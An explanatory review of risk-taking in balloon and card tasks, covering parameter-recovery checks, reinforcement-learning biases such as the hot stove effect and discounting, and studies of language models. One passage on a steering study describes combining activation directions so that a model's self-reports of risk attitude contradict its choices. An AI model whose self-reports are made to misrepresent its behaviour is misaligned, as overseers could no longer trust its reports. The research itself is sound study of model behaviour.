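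1. **Recover known values.** Simulate agents with a wide range of values for γ, belief and consistency, using the same number of balloons as the real test. Check that the estimates of γ are accurate, and that errors in γ don't go together with errors in belief.
2. **Fit agents that break the assumptions.** Include a risk-neutral agent that knows the odds, one that never learns, and one that reacts only to the last result. If the first doesn't get a γ close to 1, the model is unsuitable for an agent that may play well.
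3. **Simulate the fitted agent.** Its targets should have the same spread and the same peaks as the real agent's. A matching average isn't enough.
4. **Predict new sessions.** Compare the predictions with those of a constant target and a simple regression.
5. **Look for estimates at a limit.** Report these as "at least" or "at most" the limit, and don't average them with the others as if they were exact.
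6. **Change one thing at a time.** A different history should change the fitted belief and leave γ alone. A different reward per pump should leave both alone if the model uses power utility.
7. **Predict a different game.** A γ fitted with one stated maximum should predict the agent's targets with other maximums. If it fails, it describes the first game's choices only.
8. **Compare with stated odds.** If the γ fitted to a hidden-odds record differs from the same agent's γ with stated odds, trust the stated-odds value, which doesn't depend on a guess about what the agent believed.

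## Why agents trained by reward can stop early or late without any risk attitude

A fitted γ can also be misleading when an agent has learned the game by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times and a program adjusts it according to the rewards it receives. An agent that learns to maximise its average reward has no built-in preference for or against risk. It can still stop far from 64 pumps on the 128-pump balloon because it tried too few large sizes, its training discounted later rewards, or the reward counted something other than total points.

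### How the agent learns what a pump is worth

A simple agent of this kind stores two numbers for each balloon size, the value of collecting and the value of pumping. If each pump earns one point, collecting after *k* pumps is worth *k* points. The value of pumping starts as a guess. After each pump, the agent moves this guess part of the way towards the outcome, which is 0 if the balloon bursts and otherwise the higher of the two values stored for the new size. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (Broekens and Baarslag, 2014) describes this update. The gap between the guess and the outcome is the temporal difference error, and the fraction of the gap that the agent closes is the learning rate.

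After 63 pumps, pumping once more and then collecting earns 64/65 × 64 = 63.02 points on average, while collecting immediately earns 63. The agent therefore has to learn a difference of 0.02 points from outcomes of 0 and 64.

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) note in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that an agent is guaranteed to learn the correct values only if it keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely. Real training falls well short of this. For example, an untrained agent that chooses between pumping and collecting by coin toss will reach 20 pumps on fewer than one balloon in a million.

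### The hot stove effect

Suppose an agent has a learning rate of 10%, always takes the action with the higher estimated value, and starts with exactly the right values. Its first balloon bursts on pump 64. The estimated value of pumping at 63 falls by a tenth, from 63.0 to 56.7, so from then on the agent collects at 63. It never tries pump 64 again, so it never learns that 56.7 is too low. If the estimate had become too high by chance instead, the agent would have kept pumping, and later bursts would have corrected it.

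Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, which can look like risk aversion. They called this bias the hot stove effect.

On the balloon task, this agent can learn to stop much more than one pump too early. It follows from the update rule that if the first balloon bursts on any pump from 45 to 64, which has a 16% chance of happening, the agent will stop just before that pump in future. Later bursts can lower the stopping point further, but nothing can raise it, because the agent always collects before it reaches the pump it has misjudged.

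Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but also makes learners stay longer with options that really are bad. The same derivation also shows that slower learning weakens the bias, since a single burst can lower the stopping point by up to 64 times the square root of the learning rate, which is about 20 pumps at a rate of 10% and 6 at a rate of 1%.

An agent can undervalue an option without avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020), a learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The option's true average is zero. On average, a first estimate of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 after the ten extra samples, while a first estimate of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after the one extra sample. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1, the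 final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of learners end with an estimate below zero.

A Bayesian learner, which weighs each piece of evidence correctly, does better, and Denrell proves that its beliefs are right on average. But with bell-shaped payoffs and priors, most such learners still end up underestimating an option if they sample it more when it looks good. So most agents in a batch can act cautiously even if they all learn correctly.

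Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that ε-greedy, a widely used algorithm, can favour a safe option over an equally good risky one. The algorithm usually takes the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. In their setup, one of two levers always paid 0 and the other paid 1 or −1 with equal chance. As the random picks became rarer, the probability of choosing the safe lever approached 1. In a simulation where the risky lever was slightly better, the algorithm eventually learned this but favoured the safe lever for a long time first.

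An agent that names its target in advance faces a similar choice. Targets of 54 and 74 both average 31.2 points, but the standard deviation of the payoff is 26.7 points for 54 and 36.5 for 74. The bias against variable payoffs would push the agent towards 54.

### Discounting

Many training methods also count later rewards for less. With a discount factor δ, a reward that arrives after *k* steps counts for δ^*k* of its size, which makes agents prefer shorter routes to a reward. If the whole payoff arrives when the agent collects, a target of *k* is worth

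V(*k*) = δ^*k* × *k*(128 − *k*)/128.

Discounting by a factor of δ per pump affects the choice in the same way as an extra 1 − δ chance, on every pump, that the game ends and pays nothing. The table gives the best targets, derived from the formula, and the γ that would produce each one in an agent that knew the odds and didn't discount.

| Discount factor (δ) | Best target | Equivalent γ |
|---|---|---|
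| 1 | 64 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 62 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 45 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.08 |

A discount that seems mild can therefore make an agent look severely risk-averse. Discount factors in this range are used in practice. For example, *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used 0.95 to train agents to choose between a certain and a risky payoff.

The effect depends on when the reward arrives. Suppose the trainer gives one point immediately after each successful pump and takes back all of the balloon's points if it bursts. The total for each balloon is the same as before, but the best target is now 64 at any discount above zero. The possible gain and loss from the next pump arrive at the same moment, so discounting shrinks both equally.

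Training on a long run of balloons makes the problem worse, because every pump also delays all the later balloons. If pumping and collecting each take one step, the payoff comes at collection and δ is 0.99, the best target in an endless run is only 10 pumps. Even without discounting, an agent with a fixed number of steps earns the most points over a long session with a target of 14. A trainer who wants 64 to be the right answer should fix the number of balloons instead of the number of steps.

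### When only the best balloon counts

The reward can also make late stopping correct. Suppose the agent plays *n* balloons with one shared target, and only its best result counts. It scores *k* unless every balloon bursts, so a target of *k* is worth

V(*k*) = *k* × [1 − (*k*/*N*)^*n*].

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives a best target of *N* × (1/(*n* + 1))^(1/*n*).

| Balloons (*n*) | Best shared target when *N* is 128 | Average best result | Average points per balloon |
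|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 74 | 49.3 | 31.2 |
| 4 | 86 | 68.5 | 28.2 |
| 8 | 97 | 86.4 | 23.5 |

A trainer could let an agent make several attempts and reward only the best one. With eight attempts, an agent that aims for 97 points each time bursts three balloons in four, which would look reckless in the ordinary game. But aiming for 64 would give an average best result of only 63.8 points, about a quarter less than aiming for 97.

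If the agent can change its target between balloons, this objective can be recognized by how the target depends on earlier results. With one balloon left and a best result of *M* so far, only pumps beyond *M* can add anything, so the best target is (128 + *M*)/2. An agent whose best result is 64 should aim for 96. In the ordinary game with known odds, the earlier result shouldn't affect the target.

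### Agents built to be sensitive to risk

Some researchers deliberately build a risk attitude into the learning rule. Shen and colleagues, for example, pass the temporal difference error through a utility function before the agent updates its values. In the simplest version, the agent gives bad surprises more weight than good ones. This agent keeps undervaluing risky actions however much experience it gets, unlike one that undervalues them only because of bad luck.

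On the 128-pump balloon, an agent that gives bad surprises double weight should stop at 43 pumps if it learns step by step, and at 53 if it learns the value of whole targets named in advance. An agent with ordinary loss aversion would stop at 43 in the first case and 64 in the second. The learner's advance target is lower than 64 because a burst earns less than the average it has learned to expect, and it gives that shortfall double weight.

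Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, simulated agents that maximise the average of their worst outcomes. The simulated game had up to eight pumps, five balloons, a constant hazard and no discounting. Agents that applied this rule to the whole balloon stopped earlier than agents that applied it afresh at each pump. The same result can be derived for the 128-pump balloon, where an agent that maximises the average of its worst 60% of outcomes stops at 38 pumps if it plans for the whole balloon and at 48 if it starts again at every pump. The size of a built-in risk parameter therefore means little unless we also know how the agent applies it.

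Learning from reward can also bias agents toward continuing too long. Broekens and Baarslag simulated learners that calculated their prediction error as if they could control how a gamble turned out. These agents came to gamble persistently, while agents that assumed control only over their own actions did not.

Shen and colleagues also fitted their learner to data from people. Thirty adults played 80 rounds of a game with three decisions a round, investing 0 to 3 euros in a stock each time. The size of each investment determined the next market state. Large investments led to a route with an average return of 90 a round, and small ones to a route that lost 9.75. Seventeen people mainly took the best route, six mainly took the losing one, and seven had no clear preference.

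The risk-sensitive learner described these choices far better than an ordinary learner, improving the score by 500 points on a measure that penalises extra parameters. A model that applied the utility function to the reward itself improved the score by 23 points. For most people, the fitted curves implied risk aversion when results were better than expected and risk-seeking when they were worse.

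This is good evidence that unequal weighting describes the choices, but weaker evidence that it caused them. A risk-neutral player who stopped making large investments after a few early losses would also end up on the losing route and rarely see the better states. The game did show the most each decision could have earned, but this helps a player correct mistakes about the current state, not about states they seldom reach.

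### Agents trained on balloons

In the preprint *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices*, Price, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 400 neural networks with random starting settings on the balloon task itself. In each session of 50 balloons, the maximum sizes clustered around a hidden average between 0.2 and 1, so the agents had to estimate that average as they played. An earlier conference version, *Analogous neural representations underlying risky decision making* (Price, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the standard deviation around that average as 0.05.

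Two styles of play emerged that nobody had programmed. About 57% of the agents were "Bimodal" and tended to settle on either a small or a large size. Another 15% were "Explorers", which raised their stopping size slowly over the session. The Bimodal agents scored more points without bursting significantly more balloons. They inflated further than the Explorers when the average maximum was 0.6 or more, but the Explorers inflated further at two of the smaller averages, so the Explorers can be called cautious only for large balloons.

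Comparing the two groups doesn't show how close either came to the optimum. The derived optimal stopping point is about 0.90 for an agent that knows the average maximum is 1, and about 0.51 for one that knows it is 0.6. The comparison also doesn't show why the Explorers held back. Training ended once an agent reached a set score, and the Explorers took longer to reach it, so more training might have changed their behavior.

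### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can separate these causes more directly by retraining the agent than by studying only a record of its choices. The table gives the expected results on the standard balloon.

| Cause | Train for longer | Force pumps beyond the usual stopping point | Retrain without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little sampling | Little change if the agent has stopped exploring | Rises towards 64 | Little change |
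| Discounting | Stays low | Stays low | Rises to 64 |
| Only the best balloon counts | Stays above 64 | Stays above 64 | Stays above 64 |
| Bad surprises get more weight | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |

The trainer can force exploration by making the agent pump past its usual stopping point on one balloon in ten and learn from the result. Haupt and Narayanan offer two other corrections, which restored risk-neutrality in their lever problems. One gives more weight to results from actions the agent was unlikely to take, and the other adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. But a very small bonus left the agent risk-averse, and fully correcting the averages for unequal sampling made it risk-seeking.

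The researcher should switch off random actions before scoring the agent, because accidental stops would look like caution.

Changing the maximum number of pumps can also reveal discounting. An agent trained with a discount factor δ of 0.99 should stop at 45 on a 128-pump balloon and, after retraining, at 15 on a 32-pump one. A risk-averse agent that stops at 45 on the large balloon should stop at 11 on the small one. The discounting agent should stop later on the small balloon than the risk-averse agent because discounting matters less over a shorter wait.

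An agent's learned values can show whether it has misjudged a pump. The researcher copies the agent at its usual stopping point, forces one more pump on many fresh balloons, lets it play on, and compares the average payoff with the value the agent had stored for that pump. An agent stuck at 44 after one unlucky burst might value another pump at 43.9 points when the true average is 48.8. If an agent discounts future rewards, its values should match the outcomes once the researcher applies the same discount to them. An agent that overweights bad surprises will also store values below the true average, but its values will stay too low even after forced exploration.

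## What language models have done in balloon and card tasks

Researchers have given balloon and card tasks to dozens of language models, but the results don't show that models in general stop too early or too late. When older models played the balloon task step by step, they tended either never to pump or never to stop. Three later studies measured how many cards or pumps models chose, but didn't measure how far those choices were from the best stopping point.

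The step-by-step balloon results come from *CogBench*, a set of seven psychology experiments for language models. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used the card task to test whether models behave as they describe themselves. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with more specific questions. In a steering study published in October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues altered the internal workings of four models and measured the effect on both tasks.

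| Study | Models | Task | Measure of risk-taking | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CogBench* | 35 | Balloon | Attempted pumps | The human average |
| Han and colleagues | 12 | Card | Cards turned over | Personality questionnaires |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, questionnaire study | 11 | Card | Cards turned over | Stated intentions and personality questionnaires |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, steering study | 4 | Both | Odds of choosing more than half the range | The effect of random changes to the model |

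None of the four studies included a model released in 2026, so they can't show how the newest models play.

### Never pumping and never stopping

In *CogBench*, each model played ten sessions of 30 balloons, split equally between maximums of 128, 32 and 8 pumps, so the best stopping points were 64, 16 and 4 pumps. The prompt listed the results of earlier balloons but gave no odds. At each step, the model chose whether to inflate or stop. Its answer was limited to one token, a single digit, which left no room to reason. The temperature was zero.

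Even the best-known models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1, struggled with the balloon task, although those two matched people on the other five tasks that had a performance score. Models tended toward one extreme of risk-taking or the other. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a version trained further for conversation behaved in opposite ways but earned the same score.

The table shows what different ways of playing would produce on average across the three types of balloon.

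| Way of playing | Attempted pumps per balloon | Points per balloon |
|---|---|---|
| Never pumps | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin before each pump | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aims for 28, 11 and 3.5, the human averages from 2002 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| Aims for 64, 16 and 4 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Never stops | 28.5 | 0 |

A model that never pumps and a model that never stops both earn nothing, which is less than they would earn by deciding with a coin toss. Opposite behaviour can therefore produce equal scores.

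Even an extreme dislike of risk can't explain why one of these models never pumps. A new balloon holds no points, so the first pump can add a point but can't lose one. A player who cares only about points should make that pump however risk-averse they are and whatever they believe about the odds.

A preference for risk can't explain never stopping either. Every balloon bursts eventually, so a player who never stops is certain to get nothing. Under power utility, the best target is below the maximum for any γ. A model might at first lack the information that every balloon bursts, but after a few rounds its prompt would contain a list of bursts and zero scores. A model that still kept pumping would be failing to use that list.

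Several features of the experiment could have produced the two extremes:

- **The goal.** The prompt asked the model to "accumulate as many points as possible without popping the balloon". A model that put the second half first would never pump. The prompt later gave the goal as maximising the final score, which conflicts with that reading.
- **The answer codes.** In the published example, the model had to answer 1 to stop and 0 to inflate. A model with a habit of answering 1 would look cautious, and one with a habit of answering 0 would look reckless.
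- **The missing count.** The question in that example doesn't include the number of pumps already made on the current balloon. If the prompt stayed the same after each successful pump, a model at a temperature of zero would have had to repeat its answer until the balloon burst.
- **The temperature.** At zero, a model always gives its most probable answer, so a slight preference becomes a fixed rule.

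A temperature of zero can greatly exaggerate a small difference between models. Suppose one model gives inflating a 51% probability before every pump, and another gives it 49%. At a temperature of zero, the first model always pumps and the second never does. At a temperature of one, where models choose answers in proportion to their probabilities, both would average about one pump per balloon. The two Llama models' tendencies to pump may therefore have differed much less than their scores did.

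These results show that the models couldn't play this version of the game. They are not evidence that models tend to stop too early or too late when facing risk. It is unclear whether step-by-step reasoning would have helped, because the researchers tested it on only two of the other tasks. On the one that involved estimating probabilities, it raised accuracy by about 9% on average.

### Do proprietary models take more risks?

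Open-weight models had lower risk scores than proprietary ones in a regression that also controlled for features such as size and training method, with a coefficient of −0.61 and a margin of error of 0.11. The researchers had expected open-weight models to take more risks, because proprietary models often come with hidden instructions that might make them careful.

*CogBench* scored risk-taking as the average number of attempted pumps instead of the adjusted mean, which can't be calculated for a model that never stops. When most models either never pump or never stop, a group's average mainly reflects the share of its models that never stop. Suppose that 40% of the models in one group and 60% in another never stop, and the rest never pump. The groups would average 11.4 and 17.1 attempted pumps. The second group would look 50% more willing to take risks, although no model in either group had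 chosen a sensible stopping point.

A higher score can mean better play. A group in which every model aimed for the optimal 64, 16 and 4 would average 21.3 attempted pumps, well above both of those groups. The regression alone therefore can't show whether proprietary models were more reckless or closer to the optimum, though their poor results on the balloons make the second explanation unlikely.

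The largest balloon type also dominates the score, accounting for about 75% of the attempted pumps of a model that never stops. If such a model learned to stop at 16 and 4 pumps on the two smaller types, it would play two-thirds of its balloons perfectly, but its average would fall only from 28.5 to 26.7.

The comparison included few independent models. Six of the 35 were proprietary: GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3, Claude 1, Claude 2 and a version of Google's PaLM 2. Of the 29 open models, 24 were versions of Llama 2. Grouping related models in the regression reduces this problem but can't provide evidence about open models from other families.

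The margin of error also looks small for a comparison of six models with 29. This might be because the analysis counted each model's ten sessions separately. But a model that never pumps gives the same result every time, so its ten sessions provide no more information than one.

The safest reading is that proprietary models from 2022 and 2023 were more likely than the open models to answer "inflate" in this version of the task. That doesn't show that proprietary models have a greater preference for risk, and it is weak evidence about either kind of model today.

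### Counting cards without a benchmark

Han and colleagues gave the card task to 12 instruction-tuned models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. In each condition, the researchers ran every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures three times, for 27 runs. They then converted the number of cards to a scale from 1 to 5, on which 16 cards scored 3, labelled "moderate risk".

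Whether 16 cards is moderate depends on the payoffs. On one of the eight boards that Dijkstra and colleagues used, the best number is 23, so a player who turns over 16 stops seven cards early. On the other seven boards, the best number is six or lower, so 16 is at least ten too many. The number of cards alone can show that one model turned over more than another on the same boards, but not that either turned over too many.

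Averaging the number of cards across boards can hide even more. If each of Dijkstra and colleagues' eight boards comes up equally often, a player who always turns over five cards loses an average of 59 points a round. A player who turns over the best number for each board gains an average of 36 points a round, even though that player's average of 4.9 cards is almost the same.

For this reason, the study is not evidence that models stop either too early or too late. It was designed to test whether a model's description of its own personality predicts its behavior.

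The researchers gave the models two standard questionnaires. One measures the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other measures self-regulation, or how well a person controls their behaviour to reach a goal. Studies of people suggest whether someone who scores higher on a trait should take more or fewer risks, for five of these six traits. For example, more open people should take more risks, and people with better self-regulation should take fewer.

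Across all 12 models, four of those five relationships were in the opposite direction from the one expected, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Splitting the models by size and family gave 30 estimates in total for risk-taking, only one of which was significant by the usual test. Among the four Qwen models, higher self-reported self-regulation was associated with turning over fewer cards, as it is in people.

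The researchers then used three prompting methods to tell models to adopt a personality with strong self-control. All three raised the models' self-reported self-regulation, but none reliably changed how many cards the models turned over.

This result weakens the idea that giving a model a self-controlled character can make it cautious, but the character may still have affected the models' play. A player with more self-control might follow the odds more closely, turning over more cards on good boards and fewer on bad ones, and these changes could cancel out in the average. Comparing each choice with the best number of cards for that board would show whether this happened.

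### Stated intentions and actual cards

One objection to the personality questionnaires is that they are too general. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.2 with a specific action. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.) Questions about what someone intends to do in a particular situation predict behaviour much better, with an average correlation of about 0.47 in one large review.

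In their questionnaire study, Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models both whether they were generally cautious and whether they intended to follow a "loss-averse" or "gain-seeking" strategy in the card game. The models answered under 54 conditions that varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and the strategy asked about. The researchers then checked whether each model turned over more cards in the conditions where it reported bolder intentions.

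| Self-report | When the model played | Correlation with cards turned over | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention in the card game | In the same conversation | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Intention in the card game | In a separate conversation | 0.12 | Not significantly below the same-conversation figure |
| Big Five traits | In the same conversation | At most 0.07 | Includes zero |

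Specific intentions predicted the number of cards better than personality traits did, but their correlation with it was 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Intentions predicted behavior better on the other tasks where they should matter. In the same conversation, the correlation was 0.47 for giving in to another person's opinion and 0.67 for expressing honest levels of confidence.

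The result from asking the questions and playing the game in the same conversation may also exaggerate how well models predict their own behaviour. A model that has just answered questions about a gain-seeking strategy still has those questions in its prompt when it starts playing. The researchers found that models tended to adopt a strategy after being asked to evaluate it, even without being told to follow it. Asking the questions in a separate conversation removes this influence and is closer to how a developer might use a questionnaire to predict behaviour after release.

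However, the models' self-reports and choices were both unstable, which limits how strongly the two can correlate, so a correlation of 0.12 doesn't show that the self-reports are almost worthless. When the researchers compared matching conditions from the two types of session, the correlation was 0.23 for self-reports about the card game and 0.41 for the number of cards the models turned over. By the standard formula, the highest correlation we could expect between self-reports and cards turned over is the square root of 0.23 × 0.41, or about 0.31. The 0.12 is better compared with this ceiling than with 1, although the ceiling is approximate because the type of session may itself have changed the models' answers.

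The method also measures whether self-reports and choices vary together within each model, which isn't the same as whether the self-reports are accurate. Suppose a model always says that it will be cautious and always turns over 15 cards on the board where 23 is best. Its description is correct, but the method would find no correlation because neither its answer nor its choice varies. The researchers note that differences between models in self-reports went along with differences in behaviour. A questionnaire may therefore help someone choose between models even if it can't predict how one model's choices will vary.

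The researchers also gave the models 30 different characters to play. This left the correlation between intentions and behaviour on the card task essentially unchanged. The characters did affect how Gemini 2.5 Flash described itself, making its self-reports about the card game more varied and more consistent between sessions.

Like the earlier personality study, this one doesn't show whether models stop too early or too late, but it does show that researchers shouldn't replace the task with a questionnaire. Asking a model how many cards it would turn over on a particular board takes no longer than asking about its intentions, and researchers can compare the answer with the best number.

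### Changing choices from inside the model

All of these results come from comparing what models write in response to different prompts. In their steering study, Kocielnik and colleagues instead changed the model's activations, the numbers each of its layers produces as it processes text. Researchers can steer a model by adding a fixed pattern, called a direction, to its activations. If one internal disposition controls both how a model describes its attitude to risk and how it acts, adding the right direction should change both.

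The researchers used four small open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They built activation directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups. For the first group, which used the model's own choices, they ranked card boards by how many cards the model was inclined to turn over, then found the difference in activations between boards where it favoured many cards and boards where it favoured few. The other three groups came from instructions to take or avoid risks in the task, descriptions of people who take or avoid risks, and broad personality profiles that never mentioned risk.

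To measure a direction's effect, the researchers added it in one run, subtracted it in another, and compared the results. They expressed each effect as a multiple of the typical variation produced by random directions, and counted it as reliable only if that multiple exceeded 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Typical effect on card and balloon choices | Typical effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
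| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 on personality questions, 33.4 on questions about risk |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering directions derived from the model's own choices had a reliable effect on behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and task, but hardly changed the models' questionnaire answers about themselves. Directions derived from descriptions of people often changed those answers, but had no reliable effect on behaviour in any of 40 combinations. Stronger steering didn't alter this pattern.

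Instructions for the task seemed to affect both. But one of them told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", so the direction derived from the instructions might just have made large numbers more likely. When the researchers removed patterns related to quantities, wording and answer format, only 32% of its effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for directions derived from the model's own choices.

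The researchers could also combine directions to make a model's self-reports and choices disagree. In 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, it reported a greater willingness to take risks while choosing less risk, or the reverse. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make its self-reports misleading, but these rates don't measure how often self-reports and choices disagree without interference.

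The researchers measured the log-odds that a model would choose more than half the possible number of cards or pumps. A large effect on this scale can correspond to a small change in the number chosen. For example, if steering raises the log-odds from −4 to −2, the probability rises from about 2% to 12%, but the model's most likely answer may stay the same.

Half the range is also an arbitrary dividing line. On the card task, turning over more than 16 cards is too many on most of the boards discussed earlier, but on one board anything below 23 is too few. On the balloon task, half the maximum is the best target if all burst points are equally likely, but the prompt told the models only that the burst point was unknown. The study therefore does not show that these models stop too early or too late.

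### One attitude to risk or several?

In the steering study, directions derived from a model's own choices on one task kept only 7% of their effect on the other, with a confidence interval from 3% to 13%. The typical effect was 42, so 7% of it is about 3, which is below the study's threshold for a reliable effect.

If each model had a single internal setting for risk, a direction that increased it on the card task should also have increased it on the balloon task. The result therefore seems to be strong evidence against a general attitude to risk, provided that the direction represented an attitude to risk at all.

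A risk-neutral player who calculates the best number of cards for every board would turn over 23 cards on one board and none on another because the payoffs differ. If the researchers split the boards by whether this player chose many cards or few, they would mostly be separating good boards from bad ones. The resulting direction could represent whether a board is worth playing. Adding it would make the player turn over more cards without changing the player's attitude to risk, and we wouldn't expect it to have much effect in a balloon task.

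The researchers' checks for quantities and wording might not remove information about how good a board is. A better test would compare bold and cautious choices on the same board, for example by varying the wording so that the model chooses different numbers. If a direction built this way still failed on the balloon task, the case against a general attitude to risk would be much stronger.

The directions from descriptions of risk-takers provide better evidence. They didn't come from either task, and they consistently changed how models described themselves, but they failed to change choices on both tasks. The models' general descriptions of risk-taking are therefore probably not closely connected to their play. The models might still have a general attitude to risk that these descriptions don't capture.

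People's results also agree poorly across tasks. In a large study by Renato Frey and colleagues (2017), cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, different risk questionnaires gave similar results, but behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with each other and with the questionnaires. A general component of risk preference explained only part of the differences between people.

The human and AI results are not directly comparable. A correlation between tasks shows whether the people who take the most risk in one task also take the most in another. The 7% figure shows how much of an artificial change to one model carries over, so it isn't equivalent to a correlation of 0.07. Four models are also too few to estimate how well their ranking on one task predicts their ranking on the other.

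Weak agreement between the balloon and card tasks can also come from the tasks themselves. Suppose several players know the odds, play step by step, and differ only in how much more they care about losses than gains. The table shows where each would stop on the 128-pump balloon and how many cards each would turn over on average across the eight boards.

| Weight given to losses | Balloon target | Average number of cards |
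|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 64 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 43 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 26 | 0 |
| 8 | 15 | 0 |

*The balloon target assumes that players treat points in the temporary bank as money they could lose.*

Each player's attitude is the same in both games. But the two who care most about losses turn over no cards, so they get the same result on the card task even though they differ by 11 pumps on the balloon task. If most players in a group were this cautious, results on the two tasks would agree poorly even though every player was consistent. A researcher who wants to test for a general attitude should first choose boards on which the players would make different choices, then use each player's results on one task to predict their choices on the other.

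Sun and colleagues' findings give more support to the idea that models have a stable attitude to risk, since five of their six models kept the same order of caution across three tasks. This doesn't contradict the steering study, because models could differ from each other consistently without having one internal direction that controls risk in every task. But none of Sun and colleagues' tasks required a model to decide when to stop adding to a growing gain, so their ranking may not apply to balloon or card tasks.

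### Slot machines and imitations of people

A small Llama model often went bankrupt in Lee and colleagues' slot-machine experiments, which is clearer evidence of a model continuing for too long. Every bet lost money on average, so the stopping point with the highest expected value was before the first bet.

But every bet in the slot machine game was unfavourable, so the model could not make the mistake of betting too little. The same is true of the card boards where the best number of cards to turn over is zero. The result shows that this model gambled badly in that game, but it doesn't show that the model would also pump a balloon too many times. The first 64 pumps are worth making, so the model could instead stop too early.

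*Centaur* needs a different interpretation because its developers trained a general language model on records of people's choices in psychology experiments, so that it could predict what a person would do next. If the model stops at about 30 pumps on the 128-pump balloon, it may have predicted human behaviour correctly. Its choice is then evidence about people, and a choice of 64 would usually count as a failed prediction.

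An ordinary language model may also imitate people if its prompt asks it to act as a participant in a psychology study. It might stop at 30 pumps because it predicts that a typical person would. A researcher can check this by giving the model the same game without the role and asking it to earn points for itself. If its target then rises to 64, the lower number was part of the imitation.
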